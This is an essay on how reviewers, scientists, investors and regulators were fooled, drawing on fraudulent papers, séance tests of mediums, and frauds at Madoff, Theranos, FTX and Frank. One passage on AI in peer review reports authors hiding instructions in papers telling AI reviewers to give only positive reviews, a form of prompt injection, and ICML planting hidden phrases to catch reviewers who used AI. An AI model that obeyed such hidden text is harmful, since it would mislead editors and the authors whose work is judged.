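Reviewers' trust in an author's data does not excuse every failure to spot a bad paper. A reviewer who believed every number in Bohannon's paper could still have seen that the graph contradicted the conclusion. The editor of one journal that had accepted it nevertheless told him that the acceptance was a breakdown in trust, not a failure of peer review.

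Reviewers may also trust some authors more than others. Smith describes an experiment in which Peters and Ceci took 12 published psychology papers by researchers at prestigious institutions, put invented names and obscure institutions on them, and resubmitted them to the same journals. Three journals recognised the papers, and eight of the other nine rejected them, citing poor quality. Peters and Ceci saw this as bias against obscure institutions, but reviewers agree with each other so little that some papers might have failed a second review under their original names. In Godlee and colleagues' trial, reviewers who knew the authors' identities were more likely to recommend rejection than those who didn't.

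### Schön, Surgisphere and the MIT paper

Around 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön, a young physicist at Bell Labs, reported a series of breakthroughs in electronics, including transistors made from a single layer of molecules. *Science* and *Nature* published more than a dozen of his papers, and he won several prizes. Other laboratories tried to repeat his experiments and failed, but many physicists assumed he had better samples or more skill, so the failures did not expose him.

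In 2002 Lydia Sohn of Princeton and Paul McEuen of Cornell compared graphs from different papers by Schön and found identical noise in them. Noise is the random jitter in a measurement, so it should never match between separate experiments. Bell Labs appointed a committee of outside scientists, who asked for his raw data. Schön had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of his files, he said, because his computer was short of space. The committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined. The reviewers of any single paper could hardly have noticed the repeated noise without comparing that paper with the others.

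In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some doctors were giving to COVID-19 patients. Its data were supposedly the records of 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals, collected by a small American company called Surgisphere. The study reported that patients who took the drug were more likely to die. The lead author was a prominent Harvard cardiologist. Within days, the World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug.

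More than 100 researchers soon signed an open letter questioning the data and asking to see them. *The Guardian* found that the study reported more deaths in Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded by that date. When Surgisphere refused to give independent auditors the full data, three of the four authors, who had never seen the raw data, retracted the paper 13 days after it appeared. *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another study based on Surgisphere data the same day. Nobody outside the company has verified that the records existed.

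The Surgisphere study of hydroxychloroquine seemed plausible partly because many doctors already doubted the drug. A large randomised trial soon found that it did not help patients in hospital with COVID-19, so readers of the study could have reached a roughly correct view of the drug's usefulness from data that nobody could verify.

In the third case, a paper fooled eminent experts before any journal had accepted it. In late 2024 a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a study of 1,018 scientists at an unnamed company that develops new materials. According to the study, scientists given an AI tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize in economics, called the paper "fantastic", and his colleague David Autor said he was "floored".

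In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew about materials research asked the two economists how the AI tool worked and how the company had achieved such results. They could not answer his questions to their own satisfaction, so they took the matter to MIT. In May the university said it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the public archive where the student had posted it. The paper was then under consideration at a leading economics journal.

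Acemoglu and Autor were experts in the paper's methods and in how technology affects work. They had less reason to know whether a materials company could plausibly have made so many discoveries or run such an experiment. The economists had been considering what the results meant, but the computer scientist knew more about these questions and so could ask where the results had come from.

Most of the people who exposed these papers were also experts. Sohn and McEuen knew what noise in an electronic measurement should look like, and the researchers who questioned Surgisphere knew how hard it is to combine hospital records from different countries. But expertise was not always necessary. The dog park paper came under suspicion when a Twitter account that mocks poor scholarship drew attention to it, and journalists could find no trace of Helen Wilson or her institute.

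We only know about the frauds that somebody has uncovered, so Lagerspetz may be too hopeful in taking the end of the dog park hoax as a sign that the scientific community uncovers fraud in the long run. In all three of these cases, the papers made spectacular claims that many people wanted to check or build on. A fabricated study with a modest result might never make anyone curious enough to ask for its data.

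### Papers and reviews written by AI

AI systems make it much easier to produce a plausible paper. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written entirely by its AI system to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated. The reviewers scored one of the three highly enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned.

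This was a weaker test of deception than it may seem because the AI system had run real experiments rather than inventing data, and workshops have lower standards than the main conference. However, Sakana later found mistakes in the papers, including the attribution of a well-known type of neural network to the wrong researcher.

Invented references are a clearer failure. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated text, reported finding about 100 of them in some 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. Several reviewers had read each paper. Checking whether a reference exists takes about a minute and requires no expertise, so the reviewers probably assumed the references were real, much as they assume data are real.

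Some reviewers now leave the reading to AI. Pangram Labs, another detection company, estimated that AI had written 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference, though the estimate depends on the accuracy of the company's own detector. Some authors had already begun to exploit the practice. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 papers that used white or tiny text to hide instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only a positive review. This is a form of prompt injection. One professor defended the hidden instructions as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI.

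In 2026, the organisers of ICML, a third machine-learning conference, set their own trap by hiding instructions in the submitted papers for any AI system to include particular phrases in its review. About 500 reviewers submitted reviews containing the phrases after agreeing not to use AI, and the organisers rejected nearly 500 papers connected to them. The trap could catch only reviewers who gave the paper to an AI system and passed on its phrases without noticing anything odd, so others may have broken the rule without being caught.

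## Scientists who tested mediums and psychics

Some of the most eminent scientists who tested mediums (people who claimed to produce messages or physical effects from the spirits of the dead) accepted the effects as real. They did so even though they could watch for themselves and set the conditions, whereas a journal's reviewers see only what an author sends them.

### Crookes, Home and Cook

William Crookes was a British chemist who discovered the element thallium and later became president of the Royal Society. In 1871 he tested Daniel Dunglas Home, a famous medium who could apparently make an accordion play itself. Crookes bought a new accordion and put it in a cage, so that Home could hold one end but could not reach the keys. It still played, but the cage was under a dining table, where most of those present could not easily see it. Sceptics have suggested that Home had a small mouth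 organ hidden on him, but nobody has established how he did it.

Crookes then tested Florence Cook, a teenager who went into a trance behind a curtain. A "spirit" in white called Katie King then walked out. The obvious explanation was that Katie was Cook in a costume, so Crookes tried to see them both at once. He reported that he and several others often did, in bright electric light. But he also said that a shawl covered the medium's face on these occasions, so the person under it could have been an accomplice. In 1880 a sitter at another of Cook's séances grabbed the spirit and found he was holding Cook in her underclothes.

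Crookes's instruments could mislead him too. In 1875 he had another medium, Anna Eva Fay, hold two metal handles wired into an electrical circuit, so that a meter would show if she let go of either. Decades later she told the magician Harry Houdini that she had gripped one handle behind her knee, which left a hand free. Crookes had assumed that the meter showed where her hands were, but it showed only that current was still passing through her body.

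### Zöllner and Slade

Henry Slade, an American medium, specialised in messages that spirits supposedly wrote on slates. In London in 1876, the zoologist Ray Lankester snatched a slate from him before the spirit writing was supposed to have begun and found the message already on it. A magistrate sentenced Slade to three months' hard labour, but he won his appeal on a technicality and left for continental Europe.

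In Leipzig, Slade met the astrophysicist Johann Zöllner, who thought that space might have a fourth dimension. A being that could move through a fourth dimension could tie a knot in a loop of cord without undoing the ends. Zöllner sealed the ends of a cord together with wax, and in December 1877 four knots appeared in it while he sat with Slade. The usual explanation is that Slade swapped the cord for one he had knotted and sealed beforehand.

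Zöllner also designed tests that would have been much harder to fake. He asked for two solid wooden rings to be linked, which would have left an object that anyone could examine afterwards. Instead, the rings turned up around the leg of a small table. Zöllner let Slade substitute this result for the one he had requested and counted it as a success, although the only evidence for it was what he and the other witnesses remembered about the table and the rings.

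### Geller at the Stanford Research Institute

In 1974 the physicists Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff published tests of the Israeli performer Uri Geller in *Nature*, a leading scientific journal. In 13 trials, Geller tried to copy a drawing that he could not see, usually from inside a shielded room. He offered drawings in ten, and two judges matched all ten to the right targets.

Geller tended to fail when nobody near him knew the target. In one trial, a scientist from outside the group locked a picture in the room and left before Geller arrived, and Geller drew nothing. He also did no better than chance with 100 pictures sealed in envelopes. Targ and Puthoff thought it might matter whether an experimenter knew the target. Such knowledge would also help a cheat, who could overhear the experimenter or have an accomplice pass on the answer, although nobody has proved that Geller did either.

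In another test, which seemed to rule this out, an experimenter shook a die in a closed steel box and put the box on a table, and Geller wrote down which face was on top. He declined to answer twice in ten trials and was right the other eight times. The chance of guessing all eight correctly is about 1 in 1.7 million, which rules out luck but not cheating. Declining to answer wouldn't help someone who was guessing, but it would help a cheat who hadn't managed to see the die.

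The paper did not say who opened the box. Skeptical Inquirer (1983) quotes Targ as suggesting that Geller foresaw what he would see "when he opened the box", and prints a photograph of Geller opening it during the 1973 experiments. The experimenters had marked their dice with serial numbers to prevent a switch, but the numbers could not stop anyone from peeking into the box.

*Nature*'s reviewers noticed the problem. Alongside the paper, the journal printed an editorial that Time's *New Flap over Uri* called "almost apologetic". It said the reviewers had found the design weak and the account of the precautions against fraud uncomfortably vague. One reviewer opposed publication, one had no strong view and one was cautiously in favour. The editors published the paper partly so that other scientists could judge the work. The reviewers did better than many who read the hoax papers in the previous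 section, though many readers would have heard of the paper but not the editorial.

### Davey's fake séances

In the 1880s the Englishman S. J. Davey learned to imitate slate-writing by trickery. He and Richard Hodgson, a leading investigator of psychic claims, held séances at which Davey played the medium. They asked the sitters to write down what they had seen, then compared these accounts with what Davey had done. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi (1987) writes in *Reflections on "Project Alpha"* that some of the sitters were among the most famous psychical researchers of the time. They described things that had not happened, and they described real events in ways that ruled out the method Davey had used.

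The sitters left out important events and put others in the wrong order. Suppose a sitter examines a blank slate, Davey swaps it for one with writing on the back, and the sitter later remembers examining the slate just before the message appeared. Anyone who reads her account will conclude that a swap was impossible. Even a clever reader can't correct for this, because the clue is missing from the account. Many scientists who accepted séance reports relied on accounts like these, including their own notes.

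Some people refused to believe Davey's confession. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, wrote that unless Hodgson could explain everything, many would conclude that Davey really was a medium. Hodgson replied that the aim had been to find out how far anyone could trust honest and intelligent people's reports of conjuring.

Psi Encyclopedia's *Eyewitness Testimony (Analysis)* defends séance evidence, arguing that critics focus on dark rooms and other poor conditions, and that the best eyewitness reports deserve more respect. This is fair in some cases, but slate-writing usually took place in the light.

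Modern experiments have confirmed that suggestion can change what sitters report. In a fake séance described in *Belief in the paranormal and suggestion in the seance room* (Wiseman, Greening and Smith, 2003), an actor suggested that a table was rising when it was not moving. About a third of the participants later said it had moved, and believers in the paranormal were more likely to say so than disbelievers. In a second experiment, believers were more suggestible than disbelievers only when the suggestion fitted their belief. When the actor said that an object had stayed still although a trick had moved it, believers were no more likely than disbelievers to agree.

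About a fifth of the participants thought the fake séances included genuine paranormal events. This figure may not apply to the general public, because some of the experiments took place at conventions for fans of strange phenomena. The researchers also did not compare scientists with anyone else.

### Project Alpha

In 1979 James McDonnell, chairman of the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas, gave $500,000 to Washington University in St Louis for a laboratory to study psychic powers. The magician James Randi suspected that its staff would be unable to detect trickery, so he arranged for two teenage conjurors, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, to volunteer as psychics. According to *Project Alpha* in The Skeptic's Dictionary, about 300 people applied and the laboratory chose only these two.

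Randi also sent the laboratory's director, the physicist Peter Phillips, a list of precautions that would help catch the conjurors, such as putting only one object at a time in front of a subject and never letting subjects change the procedure. He offered to attend at his own expense, but Phillips replied that he could run proper experiments without him. Spoons and keys with paper tags tied on often covered the laboratory table, and the conjurors could make an object seem to have bent by swapping its tag with another's.

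Their other methods were just as simple. A Washington Post article reprinted in the CIA's *Recent Adverse Publicity on Parapsychological Research* (1983) describes how Edwards read pictures sealed in envelopes. The staff left him alone with an envelope, and he removed the staples, looked inside and put the staples back. Once he lost a staple in the dark. He asked to feel the envelope again, announced what was in it and tore it open himself, so nobody saw that a staple was missing. The experimenters scored this as a success.

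Phillips told the newspaper that he had once been "80 percent sure" that the powers were real. In August 1981, at a convention of parapsychologists, he showed tapes from Randi of how to bend metal by trickery, then a film of the two. According to Truzzi, the audience was openly hostile and asked how the film differed from Randi's tapes. Few of these critics were conjurors, but they had just seen examples of the tricks. The vitiligo specialists had likewise needed a warning before they could explain what was wrong with the fake photograph.

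The laboratory then adopted Randi's precautions, and the pair's apparent powers disappeared. It stopped working with them in 1982, and Randi revealed the hoax in January 1983. The comparison is unusually clean because the same scientists tested the same subjects, and the main change was in the procedure. But Phillips had also heard a rumour that the two were fakes, which would have put him on his guard, and the pair said they had not tried to cheat in the later experiments.

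The researchers thought Randi had exaggerated his success. In *The Project Alpha Papers* (Storm and Phillips, 2015), Phillips points out that the laboratory corrected its own mistake and that its final experiments were free of fraud. It had never claimed to have proved that the two were psychic. However, he also says that the staff weakened the claim in their first paper, by adding words like "apparently", only after talking to Randi and hearing the rumour. Martin Gardner, a science writer and amateur magician, thought the laboratory should have used hidden cameras. Phillips answered that secretly filming volunteers would have got him into trouble with the university's ethics committee.

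Truzzi doubts that the project should be called an experiment. Randi mainly fooled one inexperienced laboratory and a few people on the fringes of the field and had no comparison group. Truzzi also cites reports that the laboratory spent $10,000 on hosting and testing the pair.

### Do conjurors make better detectors?

A common explanation is that scientists study nature, which does not cheat, while conjurors know how to direct attention away from a trick. An article in Skeptic magazine argues that even a well-trained and observant scientist may be a poor judge of deception. This would also follow if expertise works better against honest error than against an opponent who adapts. A review of one of Gardner's books in The New York Review of Books adds that most people expect a magician to fool them, whereas some scientists are sure their training will protect them.

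But conjurors have been wrong too. In 1877 Samuel Bellachini, conjuror to the Prussian court, signed a statement that Slade's effects were not conjuring tricks. The Skeptic's *Being a magician wasn't necessarily sufficient to see through the trickery* (1989) describes a favourable report on Geller by members of a magicians' society in Atlanta. They had been in the audience at a television show. They tested him in an office a few minutes after meeting him, and did the last test on a pavement. One of them wrote that a magician's controls are specially designed to prevent fraud, but the group had hardly any.

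Magicians' opinions are also worth little if they saw only part of what happened. When a French scientist said that seven magicians had found no trickery in a metal-bender's performances, Gardner asked in The New York Review of Books whether any of them had been in the room or had helped to design the tests. He thought the performer had obviously held a bent tube so that it looked straight, then slowly turned it to reveal the bend. Shaw and Edwards had used the same trick on a metal rod in St Louis.

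The case of Eusapia Palladino, an Italian medium, best illustrates why controlling the conditions of a test matters more than knowing the tricks. In 1908 three experienced investigators, two of them skilled in conjuring, sat with her in Naples and concluded that some of her effects were genuine, although they knew that mediums used their feet. In New York in 1910, a group of academics and conjurors hid two men in dark clothes on the floor, where they could see her feet. The men saw her use her foot to make raps and move the table.

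Nobody seems to have shown the same tricks to scientists and conjurors under the same conditions and counted how many in each group could explain them. Conjurors who investigate psychics also tend to be sceptics already, so some of their success may come from scepticism rather than from knowing the tricks.

### Grief, belief and reputation

The scientists may also have had reasons to want the effects to be real. Crookes became interested in séances after his younger brother died in 1867. Berthold Schwarz, a psychiatrist whom Shaw fooled completely, hoped Shaw's powers might help his seriously ill daughter. Even after Shaw confessed, Schwarz still thought some of the effects might be genuine.

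Grief cannot explain every case. The physicist Oliver Lodge is famous for believing that he had heard from his son Raymond, who died in the First World War, but he had published a favourable report on Palladino in 1894, more than twenty years before Raymond's death. Zöllner's motive was closer to ordinary scientific ambition, since Slade's knots seemed to support his own theory.

A reputation can make it hard to back down. Phillips said he felt "exhilarated" by the hoax rather than foolish, which was probably easier because he had published no firm conclusions. But some scientists did change their minds in public. Gardner (1980) recalls that *New Scientist* readers voted the physicist John Taylor one of the world's top twenty scientists in 1975. That year Taylor published a book supporting the claims of Geller and of children who said they could bend metal. He later decided he had been wrong,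 after his own experiments produced no evidence for these claims.

These explanations are hard to separate because the same people often had several motives at once, and because historians usually look for a motive only after learning that someone was fooled. They therefore tend to overlook bereaved scientists who took no interest in mediums, and there must have been many.

### Scientists who were not fooled

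Other scientists besides Lankester saw through Slade. The psychologist Wilhelm Wundt attended a séance in Leipzig and was unconvinced. He argued that being an authority in science did not make someone an authority on such performances. In the 1880s a commission at the University of Pennsylvania tested Slade and caught him using slates he had written on in advance. Its secretary went to Leipzig to ask about the men who had sat with Zöllner, and reported that one had been nearly blind and another very short-sighted.

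The psychologist Ray Hyman, who had worked as a magician, watched Uri Geller at Stanford in 1972 and thought he was seeing ordinary conjuring. In the 1880s, Britain's Society for Psychical Research published evidence that a clergyman's daughters could read minds. Its investigators had calculated enormous odds against the girls' results occurring by chance. About six years later, the society's own members caught the girls using signals.

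Nobody has counted how many scientists attended séances and left unconvinced, so the cases cannot show whether scientists were easier to fool than other people. Mediums also had reason to seek out eminent scientists, whose endorsement would persuade far more people than an ordinary sitter's. The scientists who went on to run long series of tests were mostly those who were impressed by the first sitting. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, who decided after a séance in 1874 that the medium was a cheat, had no reason to spend years testing him.

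## Investors, directors and regulators deceived by Madoff, Theranos and FTX

Professional investors can lose money, whereas scientists who endorsed a medium risked little more than embarrassment. Investors can also hire accountants and refuse to invest until they get answers. Bernard Madoff, Theranos and FTX nevertheless deceived banks, pension funds, hedge funds and former cabinet members. Like the scientists' cases, these can't show how often such people are fooled, but court records and official inquiries show what the victims checked and what other people noticed.

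### Madoff's impossible results

Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, ran a Ponzi scheme, which uses new investors' money to pay earlier ones. Much of the money came from feeder funds, which collected it from clients and passed it on to him.

Madoff claimed to use a strategy called split-strike conversion. He said he bought shares in large American companies, along with put options, which work like insurance and pay out if a share index falls below a set level. He said he paid for these by selling call options, which give the buyer any gains above a set level. Suppose these levels are 5% below and 5% above the index's current value. If shares fell 12% in a month, the fund would lose about 5%, and if they rose 12%, it would gain about 5%. If they fell 3%, the put options would not pay out and the fund would lose about 3%.

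A fund like this should therefore have many losing months. The largest feeder fund, Fairfield Sentry, reported gains in 198 of 215 months, according to Sherwood News' *Madoff's marvellous returns*. Bernard and Boyle (2009), in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, simulated the strategy over the same period, December 1990 to October 2008, using options with strike prices 5% above and below the market level.

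| | Average yearly return | Volatility (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 share index | 9.64% | 14.28% |
| Simulated split-strike conversion | 11.68% | 10.72% |
| Fairfield Sentry's reported results | 10.59% | 2.45% |

Fairfield Sentry's reported return was believable, but it varied less than a quarter as much as it should have. The Sharpe ratio, which investors often use, divides a fund's return above a safe interest rate by its volatility. Fairfield Sentry's was 2.47, and the simulated strategy's was 0.66. Even the simulation overstated the return, because it priced put and call options alike. Real put options of this kind are relatively expensive, and allowing for that cut the simulated return by about five percentage points a year.

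A manager could reduce the swings by setting the two levels closer together, but the return would then fall towards the interest on Treasury bills. Bernard and Boyle cite another analysis, which found that Madoff would have needed to add 8.5% a year by picking shares that beat the market. A manager who could do that would not have needed so much insurance.

### The analyst who was asked to copy him

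Bernard and Boyle published their analysis after Madoff confessed, but Harry Markopolos had done a rougher version in 2000. He was an options specialist at a Boston investment firm, and his colleagues wanted him to copy Madoff's strategy so they could sell a rival product. In *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009), given to a congressional committee, he recalls suspecting fraud within five minutes and proving it in under four hours. He had run a similar fund and knew that it often did worse than the market.

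He also found that all the call options outstanding in May 2000 on the index Madoff said he used covered about $7.9 billion of shares. Madoff was managing somewhere between $3 billion and $7 billion, so he would have needed more than a third of those options, and other traders would have noticed.

Markopolos was less certain at the time than he later remembered. In his submission to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, he wrote that he had "no hard evidence of fraud, just suspicions" (SEC, *Requested Files*, 2001). He allowed that the returns might be real but come from another source, such as front-running, which means trading ahead of customers' orders to profit from the price changes they cause. He came to doubt that Madoff was front-running in 2002, when he learned that Madoff was still accepting money from European banks and funds.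 A Ponzi scheme always needs more money, but taking it would have lowered a front-runner's returns.

One of his arguments was also weaker than he thought. He testified that Madoff's returns had a correlation of only 6% with the market, and that he wouldn't have questioned a figure between 30% and 60%. Bernard and Boyle give 0.06 as the fund's beta, a measure of how far it moved when the market moved, and 0.3 as its correlation. That correlation is just within the range he would have accepted, though they calculate that the real strategy would have had a correlation above 0.7.

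### What the regulator checked

The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, and Markopolos's was the most detailed. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, summarises an inquiry that he led as the agency's inspector general. The SEC held two investigations and three examinations, but never confirmed with an independent third party that Madoff's trades had taken place. It came close several times:

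- In 1992, staff wanted records from the depository that holds American shares, but they got them from Madoff instead of from the depository.
- In an examination that began in 2004, staff drafted a letter asking an industry body for trading data. They never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review.
- In a parallel examination, an official asked the institution that supposedly cleared Madoff's trades about activity in his account. The institution replied that there had been none, and the official didn't follow this up.
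- After Markopolos's 2005 complaint, staff asked whether Madoff had held options on a particular date. They learned that he had held none, and took it no further.

The last two replies gave the staff direct evidence against Madoff, so they did not simply lack information. Kotz describes inexperienced teams who looked mainly for front-running and accepted implausible answers. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that they had experience in general litigation rather than trading. Madoff was "astonished" that nobody checked his clearing account, according to Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*.

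The SEC's staff also had doubts about Markopolos. Lamore, Nee and colleagues discussed his latest submission in internal emails (*Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc*, 2005). Peter Lamore, an examiner, wrote that talk of a Ponzi scheme had "spooked" him, but he felt much better after reading Markopolos's analysis. He thought Markopolos was after a reward and understood Madoff's operations less well than the SEC did. But much of what the SEC's examiners knew about those operations had come from Madoff.

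Markopolos did ask about a reward, but he told the SEC that the reward program covered only insider-trading cases, which might include front-running. He also said that a Ponzi scheme was the more likely explanation, so he would probably have received no reward if he was right.

### Investors who asked and investors who refused

Kotz found that many private firms had looked into Madoff and decided not to invest because of the same warning signs that the SEC dismissed. The firms had no power to demand documents. One hedge fund manager asked large brokers about the billions of dollars of options that Madoff was supposedly trading and found no sign of them, according to Hedgeweek. According to an account reposted by Trend Following, Ed Thorp, a mathematician who ran a hedge fund, told a client that Madoff's story "didn't add up".

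Other investors asked good questions but invested without getting answers. A London fund asked to send in accountants, and Madoff's firm replied that only his brother could audit it, to protect its secrets. The fund still invested more than $200 million.

Expertise may even have helped some investors stay comfortable with Madoff. Several told Markopolos that the profits really came from Madoff's knowledge of his brokerage customers' orders. Investors who knew enough to doubt the strategy Madoff claimed to use could justify staying invested with this explanation, which those who knew too little to doubt it would not have needed.

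Madoff also made his secrecy look like exclusivity. When Markopolos visited 14 French and Swiss banks and funds in 2002, each boasted that Madoff had closed his fund to new investors but would still take its money.

Feeder funds had a financial reason not to look too closely. Madoff gave up the usual hedge fund fees and let the feeder funds charge them instead. At a typical rate of 1% of assets and 20% of gains, a feeder fund with $7 billion invested would collect $210 million in a year with a 10% gain. Varma's *Madoff, Markopolos and the SEC* discusses Markopolos's point that Madoff was in effect borrowing at about 16% a year, which made no sense for someone with such a safe strategy. But not every feeder fund manager was cynical. Thierry de la Villehuchet invested his own money with Madoff as well as his clients'.

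### Theranos

Theranos claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, but it ran most of its tests on other companies' machines. In a 2018 complaint, the SEC said the company had raised more than $700 million by deceiving investors. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, had told them it would bring in more than $100 million in 2014, but it brought in little more than $100,000. An appeals court upheld her fraud conviction in 2025.

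Besides Shultz and Kissinger, the company's directors included a former defence secretary, two former senators and James Mattis, a retired general. One of the senators had been a heart surgeon, and another director had run the US Centers for Disease Control, but neither specialised in laboratory testing. Holmes controlled almost all the votes, so the board could not overrule her. When Shultz's grandson Tyler, who had worked at Theranos, told him the tests were unreliable, Shultz believed Holmes.

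Holmes falsely told investors that the armed forces were using the company's machines in the field. Mattis, a retired general on the board, testified that he knew of no such use, so an investor who asked him might have learned that something was wrong.

Much of Theranos's money came from wealthy families with no background in diagnostics. The heirs to Walmart invested about $150 million, Rupert Murdoch more than $100 million and the DeVos family $100 million. Lisa Peterson, who handled the DeVos investment, testified that she worried the family would lose its chance to invest if she asked too many questions. She had relied partly on a report with the drug company Pfizer's logo on it, but Theranos had written the report and Holmes had added the logo. A Pfizer scientist had advised against working with Theranos, so a phone call to the company could have exposed the deception.

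Some specialist health investors stayed out of Theranos. Bill Maris, who ran Google's venture capital arm, told *Business Insider* that a member of his life-sciences team had gone to a Walgreens pharmacy for a Theranos test. The staff wanted to take blood from a vein, not just a fingertip, and the firm didn't invest. But Partner Fund Management, a hedge fund with experience in health care, invested about $96 million. One of its managers testified that he had also given blood from a vein at Walgreens, but had accepted Theranos's explanation.

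The absence of most specialists doesn't prove that they were hard to fool, because Holmes may have avoided people who would ask difficult questions. In that case, specialists were less exposed to the fraud as well as less susceptible to it.

Walgreens had its own expert, laboratory consultant Kevin Hunter, but Theranos would not let him see its laboratory. According to John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018), a Walgreens executive answered Hunter's doubts by saying the company couldn't risk losing the deal to its rival CVS.

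### FTX and Frank

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that held its customers' money. The court that upheld founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction in June 2026 said he used it as "his own personal piggy bank". *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) reports losses of about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Bankman-Fried has since asked the Supreme Court to review the case (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*).

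Some of FTX's investors had checked the company carefully. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, said it spent eight months reading FTX's audited accounts, interviewing employees and other investors, and taking advice from lawyers and cybersecurity specialists. It said it concentrated on whether FTX complied with regulations and was secure against hackers. Those are sensible questions about an honest exchange, but the answers would not reveal whether the founder was spending customers' deposits.

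Much of the money went to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Matt Huang, whose investment firm put $278 million into FTX, testified that when he asked about Alameda, Bankman-Fried told him it got no special treatment. In fact, FTX's software let Alameda borrow billions of dollars of customers' money. For a time, FTX had customers wire dollars to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, so an investor who tried to make a small deposit could have noticed something odd.

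Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, said on his podcast that he had suggested FTX set up a proper board, and that someone at FTX had rudely dismissed the idea. He didn't invest. John Ray, who took charge of FTX in bankruptcy and had overseen Enron after its collapse, told the court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

JPMorgan, America's largest bank, bought Frank, a company that helped students apply for financial aid, for $175 million in 2021. Frank's founder, Charlie Javice, said it had more than four million customers, but it had fewer than 300,000. JPMorgan asked for proof of the customer count, the claim that mattered most, and Javice paid a data scientist to create a list of imaginary customers. An outside company then confirmed how many entries the list contained, without checking that the people existed.

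JPMorgan discovered the problem after the purchase, when it sent marketing emails to about 400,000 people on Frank's list and only 28% of the emails arrived. An independent firm could have sent a smaller test mailing before the purchase without showing the bank anyone's details. A jury convicted Javice in 2025. The judge sentenced her to about seven years in prison and said he was punishing her conduct and "not JPMorgan's stupidity". The bank is trying to recover $45 million from Frank's earlier investors, who argue that it waived those claims, according to Law360's *JPMorgan Can't Reclaim $45M For Frank Fraud, Investors Say*.

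### Borrowed checks

Investors often treat other investors' involvement as evidence that a company is sound. How much it is worth depends on what the others did. In an invented example, five investors consider a fraudulent company, and a proper check has a 50% chance of exposing it. If all five check independently, the chance that at least one of them finds the fraud is:

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

If one investor checks and the other four follow her, the chance is only 50%. An outsider sees the same five names either way.

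Suppose that one in 20 such companies is fraudulent, and that honest companies always pass. If five investors checked independently and found nothing wrong, the chance of fraud would be about 1 in 600. If only the first had checked and the other four had followed, it would be about 1 in 39. A sixth investor who assumed that all five had checked would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 15.

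Several checks can be no better than one if they all use the same source. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and Kotz found that this reassured them. But the SEC had relied on Madoff's own answers, so the investors were relying on them too.

The 97% figure also assumes that anyone who finds the fraud tells the others. Many firms that distrusted Madoff simply didn't invest. The Irish Times' *How Bernie Madoff made off with billions* quotes a source close to Citigroup as saying that doubts about him were common on Wall Street, but an outsider would have seen only the firms that did invest. A firm that stayed away had already protected its own money, so it would have gained little by accusing him publicly and would have risked a lawsuit.

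### Can it be sensible to accept some fraud?

Investors sometimes defend themselves by saying they expect some losses. If a venture capital fund puts equal amounts into 20 startups and one grows fiftyfold, the fund makes a large profit even if the other 19 fail, whether through fraud or bad luck. Temasek pointed out that its $275 million investment in FTX was only 0.09% of its portfolio.

A small loss is easy to survive, but that doesn't mean the investor checked enough. A check is worth making if:

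chance of fraud × chance of catching it × money at risk > cost of the check

Suppose a thorough investigation costs $1 million and catches half of all frauds. It pays for itself for someone investing $200 million if the chance of fraud is above 1%, but never for someone investing $1 million. So a small investor may be right to rely on a large one, provided the large one did investigate. Investigating also carries the risk that questions will lose the investor a good deal, which was Peterson's worry about Theranos. But a blood test at Walgreens or a call to Pfizer cost so little that these reasons hardly excuse not trying them.

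The defence works less well for Madoff's investors, because he offered no chance of a huge gain to make up for total losses elsewhere. Fairfield Sentry's reported returns were about six percentage points a year above the safe interest rate. An investor who thought there was more than about a 5% chance each year of losing everything would have done better with Treasury bills. Many of Madoff's victims also hadn't diversified. Markopolos was surprised to learn that some individuals and charities had given Madoff all their money.

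The defence also leaves out losses to other people. Well-known investors made FTX look safe to its customers, who lost far more than the investors did and most of whom could not inspect its books.

### Who noticed

| Fraud | Who found or exposed it | What they knew | Their incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff | Markopolos, though the fraud continued until Madoff ran out of cash | How options work | He had to copy the strategy, and hoped for a reward |
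| Theranos | Laboratory staff, a pathologist who wrote a blog, and Carreyrou, then a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal* | How blood tests should work, and what happened in the laboratory | Staff risked being sued, and the reporter wanted a story |
| FTX | The news site CoinDesk, after which a rival exchange said it would sell its FTX tokens and customers rushed to withdraw their money | What was on Alameda's leaked balance sheet | The reporter wanted a story, and customers wanted their money back |
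| Frank | JPMorgan staff | That most of their emails had bounced | They needed real customers |

There is no evidence that the people who detected these frauds were more intelligent than those who were fooled. Nobody measured their intelligence, and the bankers, lawyers and fund managers who were fooled were presumably able people. Relevant expertise clearly helped with Madoff and Theranos, but noticing that Frank's emails had bounced required no special knowledge.

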